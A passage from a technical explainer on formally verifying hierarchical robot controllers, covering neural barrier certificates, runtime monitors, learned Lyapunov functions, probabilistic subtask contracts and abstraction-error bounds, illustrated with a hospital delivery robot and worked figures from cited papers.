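The loop can run out of time even when the robot is safe, because the network may be too small to represent a valid function or training may have failed to find one. For example, in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) ran FOSSIL, an established tool that uses this loop, on a system whose state consists of eight numbers. FOSSIL succeeded in eight of ten runs and took about 17 rounds and 48 seconds on average.

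### How a verifier covers every state

There are infinitely many distances and speeds, so a verifier has to check whole regions at once. Earlier tools passed the conditions to an SMT solver such as dReal, which becomes much slower as the network grows.

Vertovec and colleagues replace the exact conditions with simpler bounds. Their program divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. In each one, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, on how steeply that output changes, and on the robot's motion. If the conditions hold under the worst-case bounds, the region passes. If they fail even under the best-case bounds, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the region in two at its longest edge and checks both parts. It splits most often where h or the margin in the second condition is close to zero.

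On the two systems where dReal finished, it took 635 and 1,820 seconds, while the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. On two others, dReal timed out, and the new method took 25 and 145 seconds.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues build the bounds into the training itself. Take the faulty function d − 0.2 again. On the unsafe distances from 0 to 0.5 metres, its values run from −0.2 to 0.3. Training on samples at 0.10 and 0.15 metres would find nothing wrong, because both values are negative. Set-based training pushes the entire interval through the network and penalises the upper end, 0.3. Once the penalties for all the conditions reach zero, the function is proved valid and needs no separate check. (Their systems have no actions left to choose, so they prove that a given system is safe as it stands.)

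With the right settings, the method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems. The simplest network always failed on one two-dimensional system because the system's equations of motion contain an exponential. It handled a four-dimensional linear system easily, so complicated motion can be a bigger obstacle than a large number of dimensions. Deeper networks, however, often failed on that linear system.

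Much larger systems can be verified if they have a special structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, laid out like a power grid. Their method requires a monotone system, in which raising one quantity never lowers any quantity later. In their traffic model, for instance, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars anywhere later. The unsafe states must also lie in one direction, so that if a certain density of cars is unsafe, every higher density is too. The program can then verify a region by checking its extreme corners. It needs a simulator that it can query at any state, but not the equations of motion.

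| Method | State dimensions | Networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | From two layers of 64 neurons to three layers of 128, 256 and 128 | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes, checking only |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 2 to 9 | At most ten neurons per layer in the designs they compared | 0.5 to 19 seconds on average, with training |
| Alavi and colleagues | Up to 13,659 | Special networks that are monotone by design | 13 minutes for the largest system, nearly four hours for the slowest |

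The hospital robot does not have the structure that Alavi and colleagues need, because when it is between two people, moving forward or back brings it closer to one of them. They point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their experiments use systems that are already monotone.

That leaves the general methods. A simple model of the robot and one person has about six dimensions: two for their relative position, two for the robot's speed and heading, and two for the person's velocity. Each additional person adds four, so five people make 22, compared with the nine in the table. Engineers could verify a function for one person and apply it to each of the five separately. But the robot might then have to back away from someone in front while the limit for someone behind forbids it to reverse. The proof for one person shows that the robot can satisfy each limit alone,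 but not that a single action can satisfy all five.

### Checking only the region just ahead

Most of the states that a full check covers will never occur. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a six-dimensional grid with 100 points in each dimension, which has a trillion points in total, whereas a single path through the same space needs about 100. Although nobody can predict the whole path, predicting the next few seconds is manageable.

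Their monitor, a form of runtime assurance, therefore runs alongside the controller. At each step it computes a cone containing every state the system could reach within a fixed time, given the limits on its controls. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the system continues. Otherwise the monitor finds the nearby part of the barrier, where h = 0, and checks the conditions there. The network in their experiments is piecewise linear, so each check involves only a small set of linear inequalities. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as a trusted backup controller.

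The cone must extend far enough for the warning to arrive in time. If the monitor observes the hospital robot every 0.1 seconds and the robot needs one second to stop, each check must cover the next 1.2 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds allow for the calculation and the wait until the next result. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if the checks follow this timing and the cone contains every possible state, the warning always comes before the system enters a region where the conditions fail.

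The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite and adjusts its thrust every 100 milliseconds. Six numbers describe its position and velocity. Looking up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average.

For comparison, they also ran a conventional full check, which took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the check had produced no result after two hours. The monitor did find faults in that network, in 5 of 323 simulated runs with a four-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second one. An invalid barrier function can therefore be good enough for much of what a system does, though a short lookahead also misses more of its faults.

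With a monitor, the hospital doesn't know beforehand whether the function is valid everywhere. It finds out about any failure during a delivery, when the robot immediately needs a safe response. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback may act too late if the system is already close to the edge of the safe set. The cone also includes states that the system would never have entered, so some warnings are false alarms.

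### Keeping the robot near its plan

A barrier function can keep the robot away from people, but a hierarchical controller has a further problem. Even if the strategic level produces a route that avoids every obstacle, the operational level may fail to follow it. *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) describes an early two-level system designed around this problem. In its example, a sweeping robot has to reach its charger without hitting any cats. A planner finds a safe path made of waypoints, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning drives from one to the next. The controller isn't trained to stay on the path, so it may cut a corner and hit a cat.

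Their remedy uses a Lyapunov function, V, which measures the robot's deviation from its waypoint. V should be zero at the waypoint, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step. If these conditions hold, a robot that starts where V is below some value C can never reach a state where V is above C. The states with V < C form a region of attraction around the waypoint.

If a controller halves a robot's distance x from the waypoint at every step, V = x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value each time, and a robot that starts within 0.3 metres of the waypoint stays within 0.3 metres. But a robot facing the wrong way may move away from the waypoint before it gets closer, and then x² rises for a few steps. V must also depend on heading and speed, so Xiong and colleagues trained a network to represent it.

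The planner accepts a waypoint only if its region contains no obstacle, and neighbouring regions overlap. The robot heads for the next waypoint as long as it is inside one of the two regions. If it slips out of both, a shield sends it back towards the waypoint it has just left.

On 200,000 test steps, the conditions on V failed in at most 0.3% of cases. At 0.3%, a robot that acts ten times a second would have a failure about twice a minute. One failure need not push the robot out of the region, and in practice the design tolerated some disturbance. Xiong and colleagues added noise to the controller's inputs to drive the robot off its path, where a deviation of 30 centimetres meant hitting a cat. The deviation stayed below 15 centimetres as long as they left the inputs to V alone. The first collision in that test came when they disturbed both sets of inputs by 4 centimetres on 60% of the steps.

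In a follow-up paper, *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to robots that are harder to control. They trained V and the controller together so that each adapted to the other. They simulated four robots, including a four-legged one with 58 numbers in its state, on three maps with 8, 32 and 128 hazardous zones. On the largest map, they ran each robot 100 times and compared their system with one in which a similar planner guided a controller that had learned to avoid hazards through penalties in its reward.

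| Robot | Runs with a violation, comparison | Runs with a violation, with V | Goal reached, comparison | Goal reached, with V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping robot | 83% | 3% | 15% | 97% |
| Point robot | 45% | 6% | 9% | 94% |
| Car | 98% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Four-legged robot | 44% | 8% | 10% | 92% |

A safe plan can increase violations. On the smallest map, a four-legged robot trained with a cost limit entered a hazardous zone in 9% of runs without a planner and 36% with one. Without the planner's waypoints, the robot never reached its goal, so it had fewer chances to enter a hazardous zone. The waypoints led it past more hazards, and it could not follow them accurately enough to stay safe.

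Very little of this system is proved. A robot provably stays in the region if V meets its conditions everywhere, but how often the learned V meets them has only been estimated from samples. In the follow-up paper, the conditions held on 97.1% to 99.7% of 100,000 sampled steps per robot. The system also draws a circle around each region to check that it contains no hazard. Xiong and colleagues prove that looking up the radius in a table, rather than recalculating it, never makes the circle too small. But the radii in the table come from a numerical search for the region's farthest point, which can miss that point and give too small a radius. The low violation rates are good experimental evidence but not a guarantee, as the 8% rate for the four-legged robot shows.

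Xiong and colleagues say that *HiSaRL* provides no verifiable guarantee, because they did not assume that the robot's dynamics were known. Stronger guarantees are possible when the dynamics are known. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) had already combined learned Lyapunov functions with proofs of stability for single controllers. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (2026) applies a related idea to two levels, learning the lower controller together with a bound on how far it can stray from the planned path.

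### What a verified function still assumes

Most of these proofs need a correct description of how the robot moves. The function d − 0.5 − v²/2 is valid for a robot that can brake at 1 m/s². On a wet floor, the robot may brake at only 0.5 m/s², which doubles its braking distance. If it starts braking from 1 m/s at a distance of 1.0 metre, as the function allows, it comes to rest touching the person.

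An engineer who lacks the equations of motion can learn them from data. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) allows either a formula or a learned network to describe the motion. With a network, the proof applies to the motion the network predicts, and someone still has to establish how far the real robot departs from it. The simulator in the method by Alavi and colleagues also has to be compared with the real system.

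A verifier can account for small departures from its model if their maximum size is known. In the earlier example of a robot that can change its speed instantly, if people may walk towards it at up to 0.3 m/s, the limit becomes v ≤ d − 0.5 − 0.3. At 0.7 metres, the robot then has to back away at at least 0.1 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, no action satisfies the condition, and a verifier whose model includes the wall would reject the function. The proof no longer applies if someone moves faster than the model assumes, such as a child running at 3 m/s.

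In a hierarchical system, this allowance often has to cover several errors at once. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports a planner that worked above both a conventional and a learned movement controller. The planner's safety guarantee assumes that errors in the model, the robot's state estimate and the plan's execution all stay within the disturbance the planner allows for. A larger allowance makes this assumption more likely to hold, but also makes the robot keep its distance where it could safely have passed.

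Perception is the hardest of these assumptions to check, because h is only as accurate as its measurements. A distance sensor that reads 0.3 metres too far turns the correct function d − 0.5 into d − 0.2, and the robot again comes within 0.2 metres of people, even though the proof is valid. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres, they can subtract that amount from every reading.

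A verified safety function cannot protect a person the sensors miss entirely. Suppose a hospital robot's laser scanner sweeps the corridor 40 centimetres above the floor. The beam passes over a patient who has collapsed on the floor and measures the distance to a nurse eight metres further on, so the verified function lets the robot continue at full speed.

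## How a guarantee passes from one level to the other

When the strategic level checks the plan "isolation ward, disinfection room, kitchen", it treats each drive as a single move that always succeeds. But the operational level has to find the door, wait for a bed to pass and stop the robot in the right place. Suppose that on one trip in a hundred the robot stops just outside the disinfection room, but the operational level reports that it has arrived. The strategic level then records the robot as clean and sends it to the kitchen. At five trips a day, a contaminated robot enters the kitchen about once every 20 days, even though the proof that the plan obeys the infection rule is still valid.

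The proof is conditional. If every subtask goes as the model assumes, the robot obeys the rule, and therefore

P(robot breaks the rule) ≤ P(at least one subtask does not go as the model assumes)

The right-hand side depends on the operational level, so further checking of the plan cannot lower it. While its size is unknown, it could be anything up to 1, so the proof puts no limit on what the robot does. To extend the theorem from plans to behaviour, somebody has to measure how reliable the subtasks are and include that in the model.

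### Contracts for subtasks

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give each subtask what amounts to a contract. It has four parts:

- an entry condition, the set of states in which the subtask may start
- an exit condition, the set of states in which it should end
- a time limit
- a minimum success probability p

A policy fulfils the contract if, from every state that meets the entry condition, it reaches the exit condition within the time limit with probability at least p. For the drive from the isolation ward to the disinfection room, the entry condition could be that the robot is standing still within half a metre of the ward's door, and the exit condition could be that it is standing still inside the disinfection room. The time limit could be four minutes and p could be 0.983.

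One subtask can follow another only if the exit condition of the first lies entirely within the entry condition of the second. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a ball that had to roll through a labyrinth. Both conditions required the ball to be within 0.5 metres of a set point and to move no faster than 0.5 metres per second. Without the speed limit, the ball could complete one subtask by speeding past the point and begin the next too fast to take the corner.

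The system also needs to detect when it has met an exit condition, and Neary and colleagues assume it can. The robot that stops outside the disinfection room violates this assumption. If the hospital measured success by the robot's own reports, it would record that trip as a success too, so the hospital needs an independent check, such as a sensor inside the room.

The contracts then become the actions of a small MDP, the high-level model. Each of its states is a group of situations from which the same subtasks can start. Running subtask c leads to its exit condition with probability p_c and otherwise to a failure state with no way out. A designer can fill in measured values for the parameters p_c or solve for the values that a task requires. Standard MDP methods find the plan most likely to reach the goal.

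### How the probabilities combine

Take a plan with n subtasks in a row. The chance that the first k + 1 succeed is

P(first k + 1 succeed) = P(first k succeed) × P(subtask k + 1 succeeds, given that the first k did)

If the first k succeeded, the robot is somewhere in the exit condition of subtask k. Nobody knows exactly where, but every state there also belongs to the entry condition of subtask k + 1. The contract promises at least p_k+1 from each of those states, so the last factor is at least p_k+1 whatever the mixture of states. Applying this step from the first subtask to the last gives

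P(all n succeed) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The derivation does not assume that the subtasks fail independently. A difficult drive may well leave the robot in an awkward position, but the next contract still applies if that position meets the exit condition. Each contract therefore has to hold even in the worst state its entry condition permits. If the entry condition doesn't mention the battery, for example, the robot has to succeed with the required probability even when the battery is almost flat.

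Neary and colleagues prove the same result for branching plans. If every subtask fulfils its contract, the system completes its task at least as often as the high-level model predicts. The prediction may be too low because the model treats every failure as final, while a real robot that misses its time limit might still reach its goal.

Multiplication is hard on long plans:

| Subtasks in the plan | Overall success if each has 0.95 | Needed from each for 0.95 overall |
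|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.9974 |

A plan with twenty subtasks can tolerate a failure rate of about one in 390 per subtask, whereas a plan with three can tolerate about one in 59. When a planner splits a task into smaller steps, each step is easier to learn but must fail less often.

A robot can fail to complete the plan without breaking the infection rule, for example by getting stuck in the laundry. The high-level model sends both outcomes to the same failure state, so an overall guarantee of 0.95 means that the chance of a violation is at most 5%, and it may be far lower. A hospital that is more concerned about contamination than about late lunches could write a separate contract that sets a maximum probability of the robot entering the kitchen during a given drive. Adding up these maximums over the plan gives an upper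 limit on the chance of a violation.

### When a subtask misses its target

A designer usually starts from the overall requirement and must work out what to require of each part. The program by Neary and colleagues looks for the set of targets with the smallest sum for which some plan meets the requirement. It trains the subtask that is furthest below its target, measures the result and recomputes all the targets. A subtask's new target may not be lower than what it already achieves and, once its training budget is used up, may not be higher either. The procedure ends when a plan meets the requirement or when no permitted set of targets would allow one to.

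The main test was a labyrinth with twelve subtasks, each crossing part of it. Some rooms contained lava, and entering it ended the run. The system had to reach the goal with probability 0.95, even though one action in ten had the effect of a different action.

The shortest route went straight down through the lava rooms and needed only four subtasks. The program set targets of 0.97 for two of them and practically 1 for the others, and trained only those four. After all 500,000 of its training steps, the policy for the upper lava room had reached only 0.88. Improving the other policies could not make the route meet the overall requirement, because a product of probabilities that includes 0.88 cannot exceed 0.88. The program recomputed the targets and switched to a route with five subtasks that avoids the lava, with a target of 0.99 for each. These targets were just high enough, since 0.99⁵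 is 0.951, and all five policies met them. The whole run took about 1.5 million training steps, or 25 minutes on a laptop.

In another version, the policies had only a camera image of their immediate surroundings. The lava policy did better, at 0.94, but the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route. The program again rejected the short route, this time because the prediction was four percentage points below the requirement.

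For comparison, Neary and colleagues trained one policy for the entire labyrinth. It needed about 30 million steps, and in the version with the rolling ball it still had not met the requirement after 13 million, whereas the separate subtasks took 450,000. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the separate policies are given the entry and exit conditions.

Contracts also make trained parts reusable. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and had the program solve them one after another. By the fourth, it had a policy for every room it needed. Before the ball had moved in that labyrinth, the program put together a plan and predicted that the plan would meet the requirement. The hospital could do the same for a new wing if the new corridors were like the old ones, but a wing with the same floor plan and twice as many visitors would need new contracts.

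### How much testing a contract needs

The composition result requires p to hold from every entry state, but Neary and colleagues measured the average success rate over 300 runs from randomly chosen entry states. Suppose the robot can begin a drive from ten positions and succeeds with probability 0.99 from nine of them but only 0.80 from the tenth. Random starts would give a rate of about 0.97. If the previous subtask always ends in the tenth position, the real rate is 0.80, and the product of the measured rates is no longer a lower bound on the plan's probability of success.

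Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, especially for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry states, but their predictions closely matched the measured success of the complete system in their experiments. That supports using the model to choose between plans, but a hospital that wants to rely on the predictions themselves would have to deliberately search for the worst entry states.

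Even if all 300 runs succeed, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the success rate is above 0.990. A plan with twenty subtasks needs a rate of 0.9974 for each, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 1,170 runs of each subtask without a failure. Each of the twenty conclusions would still have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong would be higher. To be 95% confident in all twenty together, the hospital would need about 2,340 runs of each subtask without a failure, or about 47,000 in total.

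Testing the complete plan takes much less work. If 59 runs produce no failures, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the plan succeeds at least 95% of the time. But those runs are evidence about only that plan. There are 30 possible drives between the hospital's six rooms, and they combine into nearly ten million ten-move routes from any one room. Contracts for the 30 drives cover all of these routes, including any the robot plans later. If the robot repeats the same round every day, the hospital would do better to test that round.

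### A learned model of each room

A contract reduces a subtask to a single number. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) instead learn a small model of what happens during the subtask and calculate the number from it.

The method assumes that a designer can draw the map of a building but cannot write down how people and vehicles move inside its rooms. Each room is therefore an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, and a program can only simulate it. For each room and each exit, the program trains a policy to leave by that exit without entering a bad state, such as a collision. Alongside each policy, it trains a latent model, which is an abstraction of the room with a finite number of states. An encoder assigns every real situation to one of these states, so thousands of camera images might become "person ahead, left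 side free". Because the latent model is finite, a program can calculate exactly how likely the policy is to succeed in it.

Researchers have often trained a large network and then approximated it with a simpler policy they could analyse. Here the policy uses the latent state to choose its actions from the start. The calculation therefore uses the same policy that drives the robot, and only the model of the room is an approximation.

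Last, reactive synthesis produces the planner, a strategy that picks an exit whenever the robot enters a room. The best choice can depend on the door the robot came in by, because the way to an exit may be safe from one door and blocked from another. Delgrange and colleagues prove that an optimal planner needs to remember only this door. The planner's model has one state for each way of entering a room, however complicated the rooms are. The hospital's model has 30 states because the robot can enter each of the six rooms from the five others.

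The calculations use discounted values, where reaching the goal after n steps is worth γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a success after 100 steps is worth 0.37. If the robot crosses one room in three steps and the next in three more, each crossing is worth γ³, and the whole trip is worth their product, γ⁶. The values therefore multiply along a route, just as the probabilities in the contracts do.

### How far the model can be from the room

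Suppose the latent model predicts that the corridor will be clear at the next step with probability 0.9 and blocked with probability 0.1, but the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The model is off by 0.2. The abstraction error L is this difference averaged over the situations the policy encounters in the long run.

A small error at each step can grow into a large one over a trip. Let Δ be the average gap between the true value of a situation and the value that the model assigns to it. Looking one step ahead, there are two reasons for a gap. The model has the wrong odds for the next state, which contributes at most L on average, and it also has the wrong value for that next state, which contributes Δ on average. Discounting multiplies both by γ:

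Δ ≤ γ(L + Δ), and therefore Δ ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 times L. Delgrange and colleagues report L for four exit directions in each of two environments, and the eight values lie between 0.320 and 0.778. They do not go on to put these values into the formula. Doing so with the lowest one gives

0.99 × 0.320 / 0.01 ≈ 31.7

Values lie between 0 and 1, so the model's value can never be off by more than 1, and a bound of 31.7 excludes no possible error. For a bound of 0.1, L would have to be about 0.001, more than 300 times lower than the best value in the paper. Delgrange and colleagues also allow for a sampling error of 0.01 in L, which alone adds 0.99 to the bound.

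Even a bound of 0.1 would apply only to the average over situations, so the model could still be completely wrong in one situation out of ten and right in the other nine. A separate bound applies at the start of a trip and is roughly the first bound multiplied by the average length of a run. If runs last 100 steps, keeping the gap at the start below 0.1 would require an L of about 0.00001.

Part of the problem is how the program estimates L. A simulation produces one next state at a time, not the probabilities of each possible state. The program therefore records the probability the model gave to each state that occurred, averages these probabilities and subtracts the average from 1. In the corridor example, a perfect model gives 0.7 to "clear" and 0.3 to "blocked". Its average is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so its estimated error is 0.42, although its true error is zero. The faulty model,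 which gives 0.9 and 0.1, has a lower estimated error of 0.34.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) show in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, an earlier version of the work, that the estimate is still a valid upper limit. But it cannot get close to zero where the surroundings are unpredictable. For it to reach 0.001, the next state would have to be almost certain every time, and people in a corridor are not that predictable. The learned models may therefore be much better than a bound of 31.7 suggests, but there is no way to tell from the bound.

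Another way to avoid sampling is to prove the policy's success probability directly. Delgrange and colleagues compare their work with CLAPS, a two-level method that does this with a certificate related to the barrier functions of the previous section. CLAPS requires a model, given in advance, of how the environment responds to each action, whereas their method needs only a simulator.

### When separately trained parts come together

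The program trains each room's policy and model separately, starting from positions the designer chooses. Once the planner joins the rooms, the starting positions depend on where the robot comes from and how the previous room's policy behaves.

Suppose the hospital trains the policy for the general ward with the robot starting at random times of day. In operation, the pharmacy policy waits until its doorway is free, which is usually just after a group of people has walked through it into the ward, so the robot follows a crowd in. Suppose also that crowds appear in 2% of the training situations and 40% of the real ones, and that the model's error is 0.01 in a quiet ward and 0.5 in a crowded one. L then rises from about 0.02 in training to about 0.21 in operation, even though the ward, the policy and the model have not changed.

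In the worst case, Delgrange and colleagues write, the errors measured in the separate rooms and the error of the joined system "might be completely unrelated". They prove that a connection remains if the training covers every situation the robot can later encounter in a room. The gap between predicted and true value is then at most

(L_entry + K × average L over the rooms) / (ξ × (1 − γ))

L_entry is the error of another learned model, which predicts the situations in which the robot enters each room. ξ is the fraction of steps at which a new run begins, so 1/ξ is the average length of a run.

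The constant K measures how much the entry conditions have shifted. The 2024 version gives a formula for its main part, which applies if the robot enters each room in the same states as in training but with different frequencies. The formula raises the largest ratio between a state's two frequencies to the power of the number of states. With 100 states and frequencies that differ by at most 10%, the result can be as large as 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. This makes the overall bound even less useful for a hospital's safety report than the bound for a single room. The theorem still establishes that the gap disappears as the errors in the rooms and at their entrances go to zero, so improving each room separately is a sound strategy.

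Contracts deal with the same shift by requiring the policy to succeed from every entry state. The guarantee then holds however often each entry state occurs, as long as the robot stays within the entry condition. But the designer has to find out how the policy performs from its worst entry state, and random testing is a poor way to do that.

### What the model predicted and what happened

Delgrange and colleagues tested their method in two environments. One is ViZDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which the agent acts on screen images while adversaries pursue and attack it. The other is a grid of rooms, each 20 by 20 cells, where adversaries patrol and move between rooms. The rooms within each environment were similar enough for the program to train only four policies, one for each direction, and use them everywhere.

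The table compares the value the planner's model predicted with the value observed over 30 runs, both with γ = 0.99. The last column is the share of runs that reached the goal, with no discount for time.

| Environment | Predicted value | Observed value | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViZDoom, 8 adversaries | 0.242 | 0.234 | 89% |
| ViZDoom, 14 adversaries | 0.165 | 0.167 | 78% |
| ViZDoom, 20 adversaries | 0.087 | 0.069 | 39% |
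| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.138 | 0.075 | 55% |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.434 | 0.010 | 70% |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 0.346 | 0.008 | 57% |

In ViZDoom with 8 adversaries, the prediction was off by less than 0.01. This error is far smaller than any the bound could guarantee, and it suggests that the latent model captured what mattered for the task. However, this evidence comes from 30 runs in one game, not from the proof.

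In the nine-room grid with three lives, the model predicted a value of 0.434, more than 40 times the observed 0.010. The agent reached the goal in 70% of the runs, so the observed value was low mostly because the agent was slow. If all its successes had taken equally long, each would have taken about 420 steps. To achieve the predicted value, the agent would have had to reach the goal within about 83 steps, even if it never failed.

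Delgrange and colleagues describe the grid predictions as consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed value and the success rate. This test is lenient, since almost any prediction would fall between the observed value of 0.010 and the success rate of 0.70. The success rate is always at least as high as the observed value because it ignores delays. In ViZDoom, the estimates of L were mostly lower than in the grid and the predictions were better. L may therefore be useful for comparing models even where the bound guarantees nothing, but two environments are too few to be sure.

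For the rows with 14 and 20 adversaries, Delgrange and colleagues tested what happens when conditions change after training. They added adversaries without changing the policies or latent models. Success fell from 89% to 39%. The predictions fell too, presumably because the planner's model reflected the more dangerous situations in which the agent now entered the rooms. At 20 adversaries, the prediction was somewhat too high but still within the spread of the observations. A hospital would at least have had a warning before sending the robot out on a crowded day. But a planner can only choose among the policies it has, and none of these had learned to deal with so many adversaries.

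The hospital crowd might also grow while the robot is working, and a bound calculated beforehand would not change. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) criticises current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static. In his example, a warehouse robot trains mainly in one corridor and later discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes recalculating the error locally while the robot operates, and treating the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data on it. This is a research agenda, and he reports no experiments with it.

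### Errors in the plan itself

Contracts and latent models both describe how well the operational level carries out a plan, taking the map as given. *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer* (Baheri and Alm, 2025) also accounts for mistakes by the planner. In this design, a symbolic planner produces a sequence of operators, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. Each operator becomes an input to a decision transformer, a network that generates actions much as a language model generates words.

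Baheri and Alm's bound on the total loss adds the planner's error to the execution errors of all K operators in the plan. If twenty operators each fail up to 1% of the time, execution alone can account for a loss of up to 20%. Multiplying the success probabilities, as with contracts, gives a loss of up to 18%, so the sum is slightly more conservative but grows in nearly the same way. In simulated grid worlds with chance events, they found that the combination did better than purely symbolic, purely neural and other hierarchical controllers, though small local errors still compounded when the plans were long.

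Distinguishing the two kinds of error helps identify the right repair. If builders have closed a corridor that is open on the robot's map, the robot will drive correctly up to the barrier and fail there every time. The contract for that drive will show a success rate of zero, and more training won't raise it, because the error is in the map.

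## Which level should carry the proof

The hospital robot has its proof at the strategic level and its learned limits at the operational level. The argument for this arrangement has four premises:

1. Strategic choices are few and discrete, so a program can check all of them.
2. Strategic errors cost the most, so they are the ones most worth ruling out.
3. A strategic decision can wait for a check, while steering and braking cannot.
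4. Operational behaviour is too complex to specify or model, so the system has to learn it.

A proof at the strategic level can be practical and worthwhile without being the only proof. Only the claim about complexity rules out a second proof at the operational level, and several working systems at least partly contradict that claim.

### Few choices, costly errors and time to check

The robot has few strategic choices because somebody drew a map with six rooms. A language model that plans work for a company has no such map, so it can write a step like "sort out the complaint from the Hamburg customer", which might mean an apology, a refund or a lawsuit.

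Having many possible plans need not make them hard to check. The robot has nearly ten million ten-move routes from any room, but checking them against the infection rule requires examining only twelve combinations of room and history. But each step must have a definite meaning. In GURU, the automation system introduced at the start, language models translate a user's request into records with stated types, units and limits, and the rules engine checks those records. A wrong translation can still pass the check, as with any specification error. So the premise holds for planners that choose from a defined set of actions, and for other planners only as far as somebody can translate their plans into such actions.

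Having few choices doesn't distinguish the strategic level from the operational one either. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) trains an indoor robot whose operational level has only three actions: turn left, turn right and drive forward. The difficulty comes from the number of situations in which the robot has to choose among them.

The premise about harm starts from the fact that the operational level carries out a bad plan as faithfully as a good one. If the plan sends a contaminated robot to the kitchen, careful driving still brings it there, and the harm recurs every day the plan is used.

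But the operational level makes far more decisions. If the robot makes 200 deliveries a day, drives for eight hours and acts ten times a second, it takes 288,000 actions, or 1,440 for every delivery plan. If plans and actions were equally likely to be wrong, bad plans would do more harm in total only if the average bad plan did more than 1,440 times as much harm as the average bad action. A nurse may also have several minutes to cancel a wrong destination, but nobody has time to intervene when the robot is ten centimetres from a visitor's ankle and moving at one metre per second.

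Which level makes the more serious errors depends on the system. If a robot drifts slightly to the left, its next action can correct the drift a tenth of a second later, but better steering can't correct a wrong destination, so errors in its plan are more serious. For a car, the operational level probably makes the more serious errors, since a wrong turn usually adds a few minutes and late braking can kill. In software, too, the next action often can't undo a bad one. An agent's plan might be to "tidy up the server", which sounds harmless, but a single tool call can delete the wrong database in milliseconds.

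A system planning a four-minute drive can easily wait a second for a solver, but a controller that acts 20 times a second has only 50 milliseconds for all the computation behind each action. Engineers can do the slow part in advance. Corsi and colleagues spent between 25 and 55 minutes verifying the operational level of each of their simulated indoor and outdoor robots before using it. During operation, the software only has to check whether the current situation lies in the verified region.

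However, a proof finished in advance can't account for anything the hospital learns later. If the hospital lays a slippery new floor, the engineers have to verify the braking limit again. But if builders close a corridor at noon, somebody can correct the map, and the check on the next strategic plan will use it. The extra time at the strategic level is valuable mainly because it lets people keep the model up to date.

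### The case for proof at the lower level

The opposite arrangement puts learning at the top and hard limits underneath. The best argument for it is that low-level rules are easier to state in measurable terms. "Stay half a metre away from people" specifies a distance, which a sensor can measure and which changes according to the laws of motion. Strategic rules often contain words like "authorised" and "appropriate", which no sensor can measure. If a manager approves a message on the morning she resigns, two lawyers might disagree about whether it was authorised.

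*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes this problem in systems for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. The systems' rules include "be empathetic" and "do not escalate conflict". A second model judges each response before the user receives it, and can have it rewritten. The paper does not offer an absolute guarantee, partly because social norms are hard to turn into criteria. It describes a trade-off between how much behaviour a guardrail covers and how strongly it covers it. By comparison, the hospital's infection rule is unusually easy to formalise, because it only concerns which rooms the robot enters and in what order.

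Driving has a good example of a formal rule at the operational level. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, published in 2017 by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving technology company Mobileye, includes a rule that defines how far a car must stay behind the car in front.

The rule assumes the worst case that it considers reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car keeps accelerating at a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The gap must be at least the distance the rear car travels before it stops, minus the distance the front car travels:

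d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the two braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s.
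- It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
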